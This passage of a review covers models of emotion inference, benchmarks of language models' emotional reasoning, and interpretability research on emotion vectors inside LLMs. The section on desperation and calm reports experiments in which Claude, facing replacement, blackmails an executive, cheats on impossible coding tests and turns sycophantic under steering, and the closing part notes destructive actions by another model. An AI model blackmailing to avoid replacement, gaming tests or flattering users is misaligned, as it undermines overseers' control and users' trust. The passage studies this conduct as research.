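| Steal | Split | 70 | 100 | 50 | 0 | Guilt |
| Steal | Steal | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 | Regret |

Money can't explain the regret in the last row, because the player would also have won nothing by splitting. Concern for reputation might explain it, since the audience saw that the player was willing to steal, and the player gained nothing by it.

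### How closely the model matches observers

Houlihan and colleagues fitted the last module to ratings from 554 people. Each person watched a clip from the show and then saw eight results, each with a photograph of the player, both choices and a pot of between $2 and $207,365. The researchers tested the model on ratings from 1,512 people, who also read a short description of each player. The 20 players described included a software engineer at Google and a doctor volunteering in South Africa.

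The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the predictions match the ratings exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. They also tested two weakened versions of the model. One did not infer motives from the player's choice, and the other assumed that players care only about money.

| Version | All predictions | Differences between individual players |
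|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

When the model could not infer anything from the player's choice, it did worse on envy, relief, gratitude, pride and joy, and could not capture surprise at all. Observers expected the most surprise from a player who split and lost everything, which makes sense if people mostly split when they expect their partner to split too. The weakened model treated the split as a random choice, so it could not use the split to infer what the player expected.

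The money-only version largely failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also did badly on joy. Observers expected about as much joy from a player who split a pot and took half as from one who stole a pot of the same size and took it all.

Even the weakened versions score fairly well overall, probably because much of the pattern is easy to predict, such as winners feeling better than losers. Predicting how individuals differ is a harder test and more relevant to an adviser, and only the full model made any real progress on it.

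A score of 0.439 is still modest, partly because observers disagreed about how to adjust their predictions for each player. The researchers also gave the model observers' ratings of what the engineer cared about, so it did not have to infer this from a photograph and a job title. Observers judged that the engineer minded being taken advantage of more than a city councilman did, and they expected the engineer to feel more envy when the partner stole. These judgments are stereotypes and may not fit a real engineer.

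### Observers' predictions and players' feelings

The 20 players were invented, so they had no feelings to compare with the predictions. Houlihan and colleagues state that they modelled how observers think about emotion and did not test whether the observers were right. They note that people predict others' emotions accurately in some situations and make systematic errors in others. A model that matched observers perfectly would make the same errors.

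Relying on a lay theory of emotion is acceptable for some purposes. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, point out that a lay theory is a good guide for a virtual character or tutor, which has to behave in ways that ordinary people understand. They add that lay theories differ between cultures and individuals, and with mood and mental illness. An adviser predicting how a woman will feel at the clinic needs to know about her own experience, and a lay theory offers only a stranger's guess at it.

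Scherer and Meuleman's program predicted the words people used for their own emotions, but only from judgements those people had supplied. Houlihan and colleagues' model calculates the judgements itself, though nobody has shown that players actually make them.

### Motives that nobody wrote in

The researchers also decided in advance which motives a player could have, and Bayes' rule can only shift probability among those motives, not add new ones. If a player stole to punish the partner for an insult, the model would classify the player as greedy, afraid of being cheated or keen to look tough, because those are the available explanations.

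To model why a woman refuses screening, someone would first have to list every possible motive, including fear of pain, the result and gossip. If she feared she had caught a disease from her husband and the list left that out, the model would attribute her refusals to another motive. Even a complete list would not be enough to identify her motive, because fear of pain and fear of the result could explain nine refusals equally well.

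The *Golden Balls* model covers only emotions that follow the result. Houlihan and colleagues left out hope and fear because these concern a future that is still uncertain. EMA has a crude rule for fear, which applies to anything bad that may or may not happen, so the program would need a good account of the woman's beliefs to identify what she fears.

Another simplification is that the simulated players are roughly rational and choose the worse option only through random noise. They don't avoid thinking about something because it frightens them, as some people do with cancer. Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad (2022) include more of this irrationality in *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind*. In their network, beliefs and goals affect emotions, emotions can change goals, and personality and bias influence both. They fitted it separately to 15 people and report that it predicted each person's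 state of mind and behaviour well. Personal models therefore seem possible, although 15 people is a very small test and the researchers had to design the network by hand.

Even a correct prediction may contain too little information if it is only a number. Ong, Soh and colleagues give the example of John, whose anger is rated 6 out of 7. The rating doesn't show whom he is angry with or whether the anger will pass or become a lifelong resentment, and without knowing that, it is hard to predict what he will do or know how to help him. They propose writing theories of emotion as programs that include some randomness, can learn from data, and have parts other researchers can replace. This would make theories easier to compare and reuse, but someone would still have to decide what the program represents.

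With an explicit model, one can predict how someone would feel in situations that haven't happened. To find out how the woman would feel if she believed the test was painless, one changes that belief and reruns the calculation. Advice depends heavily on such hypothetical reasoning, which Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, list among the abilities that researchers had yet to model. One can also see which belief or desire led to the model's answer.

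The hard part is turning an ordinary situation into numbers. "Split or Steal" has two choices per player and a pot of known size, but Houlihan and colleagues admit that most real social situations are much harder to break down. They also wrote in 2023 that language models did not yet come close to the causal reasoning that children develop, and that explicit models of the mind would be necessary to fully capture social understanding. Language models have improved greatly since then, and they can read a woman's account of why she stayed at home without anyone first listing her possible reasons.

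## How well language models reason about other people's emotions

Language models can read ordinary stories, so researchers can ask them the same questions about emotion that they ask people. In 2024, Gandhi and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, but the study is a good place to start because its design makes clear what such a test measures.

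### Stories with known causes

The researchers began with a template in which an outcome and two appraisals together cause an emotion. In half the stories, the appraisals were whether the outcome suited the person's goals and whether the person had any control over it. In the other half, they were whether the outcome was safe and whether the person expected it.

A language model then filled in the template, writing two versions of each part. In a story about Amy's college applications, she wants to attend either the state college or the private one, she thinks she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random, and one college or the other admits her, which makes eight versions in all. The emotion for each version came from appraisal theory. For example, if Amy gets what she wanted, she is joyful if she thought she had control and grateful if she didn't.

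Each question left out one of the four parts. Readers might have to infer Amy's emotion from the other three, or work out from her joy which college she had wanted. This gave 32 questions per story, or 640 across the 20 stories. The researchers then asked all 640 again with a computer-generated face added, for a total of 1,280.

The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 per question, and measured how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others. They also scored the models against the majority. Participants chose from four options for questions about emotion and from two for all other questions. The table gives some of the results for questions without faces.

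| What readers had to infer | People | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goal and control stories) | 64.0% | 62.3% (Claude) |
| Whether the outcome suited the person's goals | 86.1% | 88.6% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the person had control | 72.8% | 86.8% (Claude) |
| Outcome (safety and expectation stories) | 76.1% | 89.2% (Claude) |
| Whether the outcome was safe | 70.3% | 60.9% (Claude) |

When a test counts the most common human answer as correct, a model can outscore people without understanding emotions better than they do. Suppose 70% of people say that a character feels devastated and 30% say resigned. A model that answers "devastated" scores 100% on that question, while people average 70%. The minority may have good reasons for their answer, and because the character is fictional, nobody can ask her which answer is right.

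Gandhi and colleagues did not treat the emotions assigned by theory as the correct answers, because individual people often matched the majority's answer better than those labels did. Other researchers have scored answers against such labels, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Tests with an answer key

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions ask what someone should do about an emotion. The models, tested in December 2024 and January 2025, averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

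The human scores came from the studies that originally validated the tests. One sample was 112 Australian undergraduates, who are not an obvious standard for an adviser. Experts decided the right answers for one test, and the others relied largely on psychological theory. On the test that includes Alfonso, the answer key follows appraisal theory, and people scored 60% against the models' 78%. Some of the people's "mistakes" may be cases where the theory is wrong about what most people would feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises a related concern that researchers studying empathy in language models have only superficially adapted tests designed for humans.

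The models may also have seen the questions before, since the full item lists for three of the tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues partly addressed this by having ChatGPT-4 write new questions and answers for all five tests. The 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult, and another group judged that 88% of the new scenarios were not close copies of any original. A model that could only recite the tests could not have written these questions. Writing a good test question takes knowledge of how emotions usually work, but an adviser also has to notice when someone's case is unusual.

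Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, looked for signs that models were using shortcuts. They wrote 432 short scenarios, each based on the game "Split or Steal", a business deal, or a couple deciding whether to commit to each other. The scenarios varied in what each person chose, whether the result seemed fair and who was responsible. Four models then chose one of six emotions and rated how strong various emotions would be.

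Some models, especially Google's Gemma 7B, gave high ratings for anger whenever a scenario mentioned unfairness, whatever the two players had done. Responsibility made little difference, although in appraisal theory it distinguishes anger from regret. When Yeo and Jaidka gave the models an emotion and asked what had happened, the models tended to link anger, disappointment and regret to the same event, in which the person cooperated and the other player did not.

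A rule like "unfairness means anger" gives the right answer in most stories, so a test made up of typical stories can't show whether a model is reasoning or applying such a rule. The four models tested chose the emotion predicted by theory 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. These results are weak evidence about current systems, because three of the models were small and the fourth was OpenAI's o3-mini. No people took the test, so it's unclear how often a person would have agreed with the answer key.

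### Real events and the people who lived through them

A better test would use real events and compare each answer with what the person involved felt. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 stories from people in the UK and the US. Each person described a recent event that had affected them emotionally, and a chatbot helped them turn it into a story of about 95 words.

The storytellers then wrote about how they had appraised the event: how much it mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who or what was most responsible. They also rated 22 statements, such as "I saw this situation coming", on a five-point scale. They rated how positive and how negative they had felt, and chose every emotion that applied from ten positive and ten negative groups of words.

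For 500 of the stories, five other people read only the story and tried to guess how the storyteller had answered. Six models did the same for all 1,000 stories. The storyteller's answers were the standard for both people and models, so a model got credit for matching them even if most observers would have disagreed.

In the table, the first column of numbers is the error in the appraisal ratings, where 0 is perfect and lower is better. The other two columns show how well each model or observer chose emotion labels. For each story, the score is

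F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of chosen labels that the storyteller had also chosen, and R is the share of the storyteller's labels that the model or observer found. The table gives the average over stories, and 1 is perfect.

| | Appraisal error | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.615 | 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.490 | 0.639 |
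| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.556 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 | 0.513 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.450 | 0.601 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.441 | 0.593 |
| EmoLLaMA | 0.443 | 0.224 | 0.532 |

The last two are small models that other researchers had trained for counselling and for analysing emotion. PsyLLM had the lowest appraisal error of all the models, but it still wasn't good at choosing emotions.

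Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the storytellers' ratings better than a typical individual human observer did on 20 of the 22 statements. Averaging the five observers' ratings for each story would probably have reduced the human error, though, because individual quirks would partly cancel out.

How weak the models appear on positive emotions depends partly on the measure. When Sun and colleagues pooled the labels from all stories instead of averaging story by story, Claude scored slightly higher than the observers (0.535 against 0.525) and GPT-5.2 slightly lower (0.517). More than half of the storytellers had reported no positive emotion, and the models probably lost points on those stories by attributing one to them. The models also missed some positive emotions that storytellers had reported. Observers identified 60% of the cases in which someone had felt hopeful, compared with 43% for Claude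 and 32% for GPT-5.2.

Of the appraisals, the models were best at judging how much an event mattered and worst at judging certainty, control and responsibility. Sun and colleagues point out that children also learn to judge whether something is good or bad for a person before they can judge control and blame. Human observers found many of the same questions hard, but the weakness is still a drawback in a model that advises people on screening, where confidence in coping with the test seems to matter so much.

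Sun and colleagues also conclude that the models fell short in their written explanations of how the storyteller had appraised the event, but the evidence is mixed. Two evaluators who read explanations for 100 stories judged 57% of Claude's to be consistent with the storyteller's own, compared with 45% of the human observers'. When asked to pick the best explanation, they chose the human observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. The evaluators picked the same explanation in only 22% of cases, so this ranking is very weak evidence.

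The individual explanations are more informative. One man watched his basketball team lose and wrote that he wasn't in control because he was just watching from home. The human observer wrote nearly the same thing. Claude added that the man felt "completely powerless and frustrated". In another story, a friend's elderly mother had died after a long illness, and the storyteller wrote that the death hadn't really helped or hurt. The observer assumed it had hurt, whereas Claude recognised from the story that it mostly hadn't.

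To test whether the models used appraisals at all, Sun and colleagues chose cases where the storyteller and an observer had judged some aspect of an event in opposite ways. They gave each model the storyteller's explanation, then replaced it with the observer's. If a model uses the explanation, its predictions should rise where the observer's answers were higher than the storyteller's and fall where they were lower.

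Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen mostly did this, particularly for negative emotions, while EmoLLaMA barely responded. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly than the first three, although both had labelled negative emotions better than human observers. A model can therefore score well largely by associating certain kinds of event with certain emotions. Sun and colleagues note that passing their test doesn't prove that a model reasons causally either.

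### When reasoning makes the answer worse

In Gandhi and colleagues' study, asking the models to think step by step raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average. GPT-4's agreement on whether an outcome suited someone's goals rose from 71% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they had each model write out the storyteller's appraisals and then use this text to predict the emotions. All six models got worse at labelling negative emotions. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.630 to 0.527, below the human observers' score, and Claude's fell from 0.639 to 0.584. Four models also became less accurate at rating appraisals. The models tended to describe feelings in exaggerated language, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this may have distorted the models' predictions.

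The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Gandhi and colleagues' stories state most of the appraisals, so step-by-step reasoning combines known facts. In *CAREBench*, the model has to infer the appraisals, and it may then treat its inference as a fact. If a model writes that the woman with nine refusals is terrified of a diagnosis, it will probably then predict despair, even if she actually dreads the pain.

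*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes a similar pattern in video clips where people's feelings differed from what they showed. GPT-5 identified the feeling in 50% of cases. Its accuracy rose to 60% when researchers supplied appraisals from a separate analysis, but barely changed when GPT-5 had to work out the appraisals itself.

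Sun and colleagues switched off the models' built-in thinking modes because a pilot study had found no significant benefit from them. A model that reasons for longer might check its guesses against the story, so their result may not apply to newer systems.

Training can also teach a model to reason about appraisals. *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to work through the facts, the user's needs, the user's appraisal, the resulting emotion and a strategy for the reply. During training, the model also predicted how each reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and feelings, and another model scored how plausible the prediction was.

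In everyday emotional conversations, the trained model succeeded 92.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% before training and 86.4% for a version without the appraisal structure. Learning the structure in the first stage of training lowered factual accuracy in medical conversations from 87.5% to 76.1%. Accuracy then rose to 91.9% after a second stage that rewarded both accuracy and emotional skill.

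The users were simulated, and other models did most of the scoring. The results suggest that reasoning about appraisals can produce replies that language models rate highly. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their model's guesses about real people were right.

### Less varied than people

People who read the same story often disagree about how the person in it feels, and an adviser that understood emotions well would know which stories are likely to divide them. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four open models, but not on GPT-5.2 or Claude, which might have done better. They had each model rate the same story several times, then checked whether its ratings varied most on the appraisals that observers disagreed about. The correlation was 0.20 for Qwen and below 0.1 for the other three. Telling the models to answer as a person of a certain background and personality made little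 difference.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) covers newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers gave 72 people in the US and eight language models short scenarios such as "imagine that you recently...", each ending with a named emotion. The 270 scenarios covered 15 emotions, and people and models rated how they would appraise each scenario on 17 scales.

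Language models' appraisals of situations involving the same emotion, such as guilt, were more alike than people's and more distinct from their appraisals of other emotions. A simple classifier that saw only the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 out of 1 at identifying which emotion a model had been rating, compared with 0.26 for people's ratings. Ratings from GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most uniform within each emotion and the most sharply separated between emotions, so this tendency has not faded as models have improved.

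Part of the variety in the human ratings is surely noise, because each scenario had fewer than four raters on average. But the researchers report that the difference remained when they controlled for this. Each person's way of appraising was also fairly stable between the two halves of their scenarios, with a correlation of 0.66, so much of the variety is probably real.

Removing the name of the emotion from the scenario reduced the gap without closing it. Asking the models to answer as people of different nationalities changed almost nothing. Assigning them strong personality traits made their answers more varied, but the traits that added the most variety also moved the answers further from people's.

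Different models also resembled one another more than different groups of people did, so a second chatbot's opinion on whether the first has understood someone is not very independent. If models treat guilt as more or less the same for everyone, their advice should suit the typical guilty person but may suit others badly.

### Tests from autumn 2026

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, September 2026) tests seven language models on scenes in which one event makes one person feel good and another feel bad. In one scene, Maya gets an early acceptance email, and Jordan sees it and confronts her because he thought they were applying as a pair. The scenes don't name any emotions. The models chose one of five positive emotions for one person and one of five negative emotions for the other.

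GPT-5.5 did best, with 67.3 out of 100, while the two human annotators scored 93.0. Positive emotions were again the hardest to identify. GPT-5.5 found only 20% of the cases of joy and mislabelled most of the rest as relief.

The human score overstates human accuracy, because the same annotators set the correct answers by discussing the cases they disagreed about. Before that discussion, they had agreed on 84% of the positive emotions and 89% of the negative ones. Six of the seven models scored within about three points of one another, although one of the six was a Llama model from 2024. Models of such different strength may score similarly partly because they use words such as "relief" more loosely than the annotators did.

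GPT-5.5 scored higher on scenes that depended on what people saw, heard or knew (70.0) than on scenes that depended on a physical event such as a spill (64.9), so working out what each person knew was evidently not its main difficulty.

*PerSo* (October 2026) tested models on what people believe, feel and intend while someone is trying to persuade them. Emotion was the hardest of the three for every model, with scores between 20.5% and 59%. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 6 points behind the best human participant on emotion and 2 points behind on belief. Human annotators also agreed least about emotion, so part of the difficulty is that the text is ambiguous about what people feel.

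None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Their scores show where slightly older models went wrong, and current models may do better.

### Matching observers and matching the person

Stronger models will probably keep getting better at predicting what a typical reader would say about a story. This ability helps an adviser only to the extent that the typical reader is right. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's judgements of an event were closer to observers' than to those of the people who had experienced it.

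El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much it matters whether emotion labels come from observers or from the speakers themselves. They trained models on podcast recordings that observers had labelled, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They also tested a language model, gpt-oss-20B, on the transcripts. They scored agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no agreement.

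Most models scored about 0.3 at judging how positive the speakers felt, but scores for judging how calm or excited they felt were close to 0. Human observers of the same monologues agreed with the speakers about equally badly, at 0.30 and −0.04. Even a model that imitated these observers perfectly would be almost useless for telling how calm or excited a speaker was.

The exception was speech about things that mattered personally to the speaker. In the monologues with the highest personal significance, gpt-oss-20B's agreement on how positive the speaker felt reached 0.8, while at low significance it fell to nearly 0. The same model had judged which monologues were significant, and El-Tawil and colleagues recommend that experts check those judgements. Still, the result makes sense, because people often make their feelings clear when they talk about something important to them. A woman who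 replies that nothing in particular puts her off screening reveals very little about how she feels.

The people in these studies were also mostly English speakers. Gandhi and colleagues recruited native speakers, Sun and colleagues recruited in the UK and the US, and the scenes with two people came from stories on an English-language Reddit forum. If Lazarus was right that failing through lack of effort feels different in Japan and the United States, a model that matches American observers may misjudge how someone in Japan feels.

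All six models in *CAREBench* predicted a storyteller's appraisal ratings better when Sun and colleagues gave them the storyteller's own explanation of the event, including how it had mattered and who was responsible. The two leading models improved only slightly. Claude's error fell from 0.357 to 0.338 and GPT-5.2's from 0.365 to 0.343, so their predictions were still typically off by about a third of the scale.

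## How emotion concepts work inside a language model

To learn how a model arrived at an answer, which a test score doesn't show, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while it processes text. They have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotion concepts, and changing the patterns changes what the model does.

Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. What people write depends on how they feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model that detects the anger early will predict the rest of the complaint better, so training favours internal patterns that track it. Training rewards the model for predicting the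 customer's next words, whether or not the model is right about the customer's feelings.

In a second stage, the company trains the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. No developer can specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in the first stage, including how they behave when afraid or desperate.

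### From stories to vectors

The most detailed study of these patterns is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in this activity that corresponds to one emotion concept, in other words a particular pattern of higher and lower numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors in five steps:

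1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.
3. They ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, when the emotion should have become apparent.
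4. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common.
5. They recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from every vector.

As a formula, the vector for emotion e is

v_e = (I − UUᵀ)(μ_e − μ̄)

where μ_e is the average for that emotion and μ̄ the average across all emotions. The columns of U are the neutral directions that together explain half the variation in the neutral dialogues, and multiplying by (I − UUᵀ) removes them. Suppose there were only two activations, which averaged (5, 3) for fear and (4, 1) across all emotions. The difference is (1, 2). If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, removing that direction leaves (0, 2) as the fear vector. The more strongly the activations on a new text point in this direction, the more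 active the vector is.

Each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion, but it could have been responding to their vocabulary. The researchers therefore wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activity just before Claude's reply increased for the "afraid" vector and decreased for the "calm" vector. Since the other words stayed the same, the vectors must have been responding to what the dose meant.

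*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested whether emotion can be detected in the activations of six other models when the texts contain no emotion keywords. Simple classifiers trained on those activations separated emotional texts from neutral ones perfectly. Identifying which emotion a text conveys is harder.

### Adding a vector to change a choice

An active vector might have no effect on what the model does. Researchers test this by adding the vector to the activations while the model runs (called steering) and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

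Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities. From these choices they gave each activity an Elo score, a chess rating that rises with each win and rises more when the opponent is strong. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated Claude's "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated its "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

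The researchers then added a vector while Claude processed half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the shift in scores closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

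This is good evidence that the vectors affect Claude's stated preferences. The intervention was strong, though, since the added vector was half the size of a typical activation. It may also have worked by making the activity seem more pleasant, much as adding the word "delightful" to its description would.

### The speaker and the other party

A model that talks to people has to distinguish their emotions from those of the character it plays. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the user's emotion and Claude's should differ. In one, a user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. Emotion vector activity at the end of the user's message was barely correlated with activity just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

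The researchers also looked for separate vectors for each party, using dialogues in which a person and an AI had randomly assigned emotions. They found one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. The two sets point in almost unrelated directions, although the emotions are arranged similarly within each. Neither set is specific to the assistant or the user, and the researchers found both again after replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. Claude therefore seems to represent its character's emotions with the same vectors it uses for anyone else's.

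The vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, and they don't record a lasting mood. When a text returns to a friend it earlier described as calm, the "calm" vector becomes active again.

An adviser would benefit from a more lasting record of a person's feelings, especially hidden ones. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to find such a record, and it identified a character's hidden emotion in 76% of test dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But each scenario began with a description of the character's emotional state, so this doesn't show that Claude can detect a fear that nobody has mentioned. On ordinary documents, the classifier responded most to passages with little emotional content, and they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

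### Desperation, calm and conduct

The vectors also affected how Claude behaved under pressure. In one scenario, Claude played a company's email assistant that was facing replacement and had discovered a damaging secret about the executive in charge. Claude could use the secret as blackmail or leave it alone. In another scenario, Claude had to write a program to add up lists of numbers, but no honest solution could run fast enough to pass the tests. Claude could admit this or write a program that worked only for the kind of lists in the tests.

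The table shows how often Claude chose blackmail or cheating when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at a tenth of the strength they had used for preferences.

| Change | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. On seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added.

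When the researchers subtracted "calm", Claude's reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often on the summing task, but its reasoning seemed composed and showed no sign of desperation. A model's tone can therefore be a poor guide to what is influencing it.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, and subtracting "nervous" made it more common, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative. Subtracting "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude harsher, while adding them made it more sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy). For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally replied that this was probably coincidence and suggested a way to test it, but with "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound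 gift".

### Evidence from other models

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, the numbers that define the model, so outside researchers have repeated the work on open models. Most have started with how the vectors are arranged. Claude's vectors differ most along a direction that roughly matches valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and second most along one that roughly matches arousal, or how intense it is. Psychologists find the same two dimensions in people's ratings of emotion words.

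*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) closely followed the original method on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had no assistant training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
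| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (best layer) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus 8B (best layer) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The valence result is robust, but the arousal result depends on the method. Van der Ben and colleagues got arousal correlations of at most 0.21 when Apertus, rather than Gemma, wrote the stories. Hollowell didn't count arousal as replicated because it appeared only with the full list of 171 emotions and in later layers.

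Gemma 2 had only learned to predict text, so assistant training can't have produced this arrangement. The arrangement is also weak evidence of understanding, because Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the numbers Gemma assigns to words before it processes any context. Sofroniew's team didn't find the arrangement surprising.

The evidence that the vectors affect behaviour is more mixed. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports consistent effects in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. *Gemotions*, an online project, repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail 86% of the time without steering, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with it added. These differences are in the expected direction, but with 100 trials per condition, they could be due to chance.

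Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models and had them classify tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. A model can evidently contain information about emotion but make little use of it for a related task.

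The best evidence from open models is an experiment by Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. A model wrote several passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The model then processed the finished text again while the researchers added a vector for positive or negative feeling, but only during the passages about one place. They then removed the vector and asked the model which place it preferred.

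The visible text was identical in every condition, and only the model's stored computations differed. Positive steering still made models more likely to choose the steered place, and negative steering made them less likely to. The effect was robust in five of seven models, and steering along random directions had much smaller effects. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The models therefore seem to have stored something like "this place is good", which could inform anyone's choice, rather than a memory of having felt good there.

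Emotion vectors aren't limited to text. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors from written stories and added them while three models processed photographs of faces. The story vectors changed which emotion the models identified about as much as vectors taken from pictures did. But the vectors depended on the training examples used. Those from one collection of faces placed fear close to anger, while those from most other sources placed it closer to surprise. Emotion vectors can therefore have the same labelling problems as emotion recognition.

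### Appraisals inside the model

Emotional cognition also involves appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as who caused it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for these judgements inside open models. They used 6,800 short accounts of real events. The writers of these accounts had named their own emotion and rated the event on 23 appraisals.

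In Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, researchers found a direction for each appraisal and removed its overlap with the others. Strengthening "other-agency", the judgement that someone else was responsible, made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Strengthening pleasantness produced more joy and pride. The program EMA has a similar rule for anger, but its programmers wrote that rule themselves, while Llama learned the link from text.

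These interventions worked only in the middle layers. Tak and colleagues admit that the appraisals may merely accompany the emotion, so it is unclear whether the model infers anger from its appraisal of who was responsible. They analysed only events where the model's label matched the writer's, so the results don't explain the model's mistakes.

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) explains some of the mistakes models make with emotions. Shu and colleagues used a tool that breaks activations into many features, then switched features off to see which ones affected the model's answer. Across seven open models, fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust depended on many weak ones. The disgust features were often active together with the anger features and had less influence than them, which helps explain why models confuse the two emotions. Shu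 and colleagues corrected some of the errors by strengthening the weak features.

### Emotions or situations

The vectors may track situations rather than emotions, as Peiris (2026) proposes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. A model that has failed a task several times is like someone running out of options. Writers often describe people in that position as desperate, so a "desperate" vector would activate even if the model represented only the lack of options.

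Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Desperation rose before the model cheated, but in other tests vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for negative emotions and for perfectionism, a personality trait, made the model stop and think. Peiris argues that a single explanation based on situations accounts for these results better than a separate emotional explanation for each case.

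This is a serious objection, because the method can't easily separate the two. A story about a desperate character is nearly always also about someone with few options left. Another of Peiris's examples is weaker. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, which Peiris thinks is odd for an emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right.

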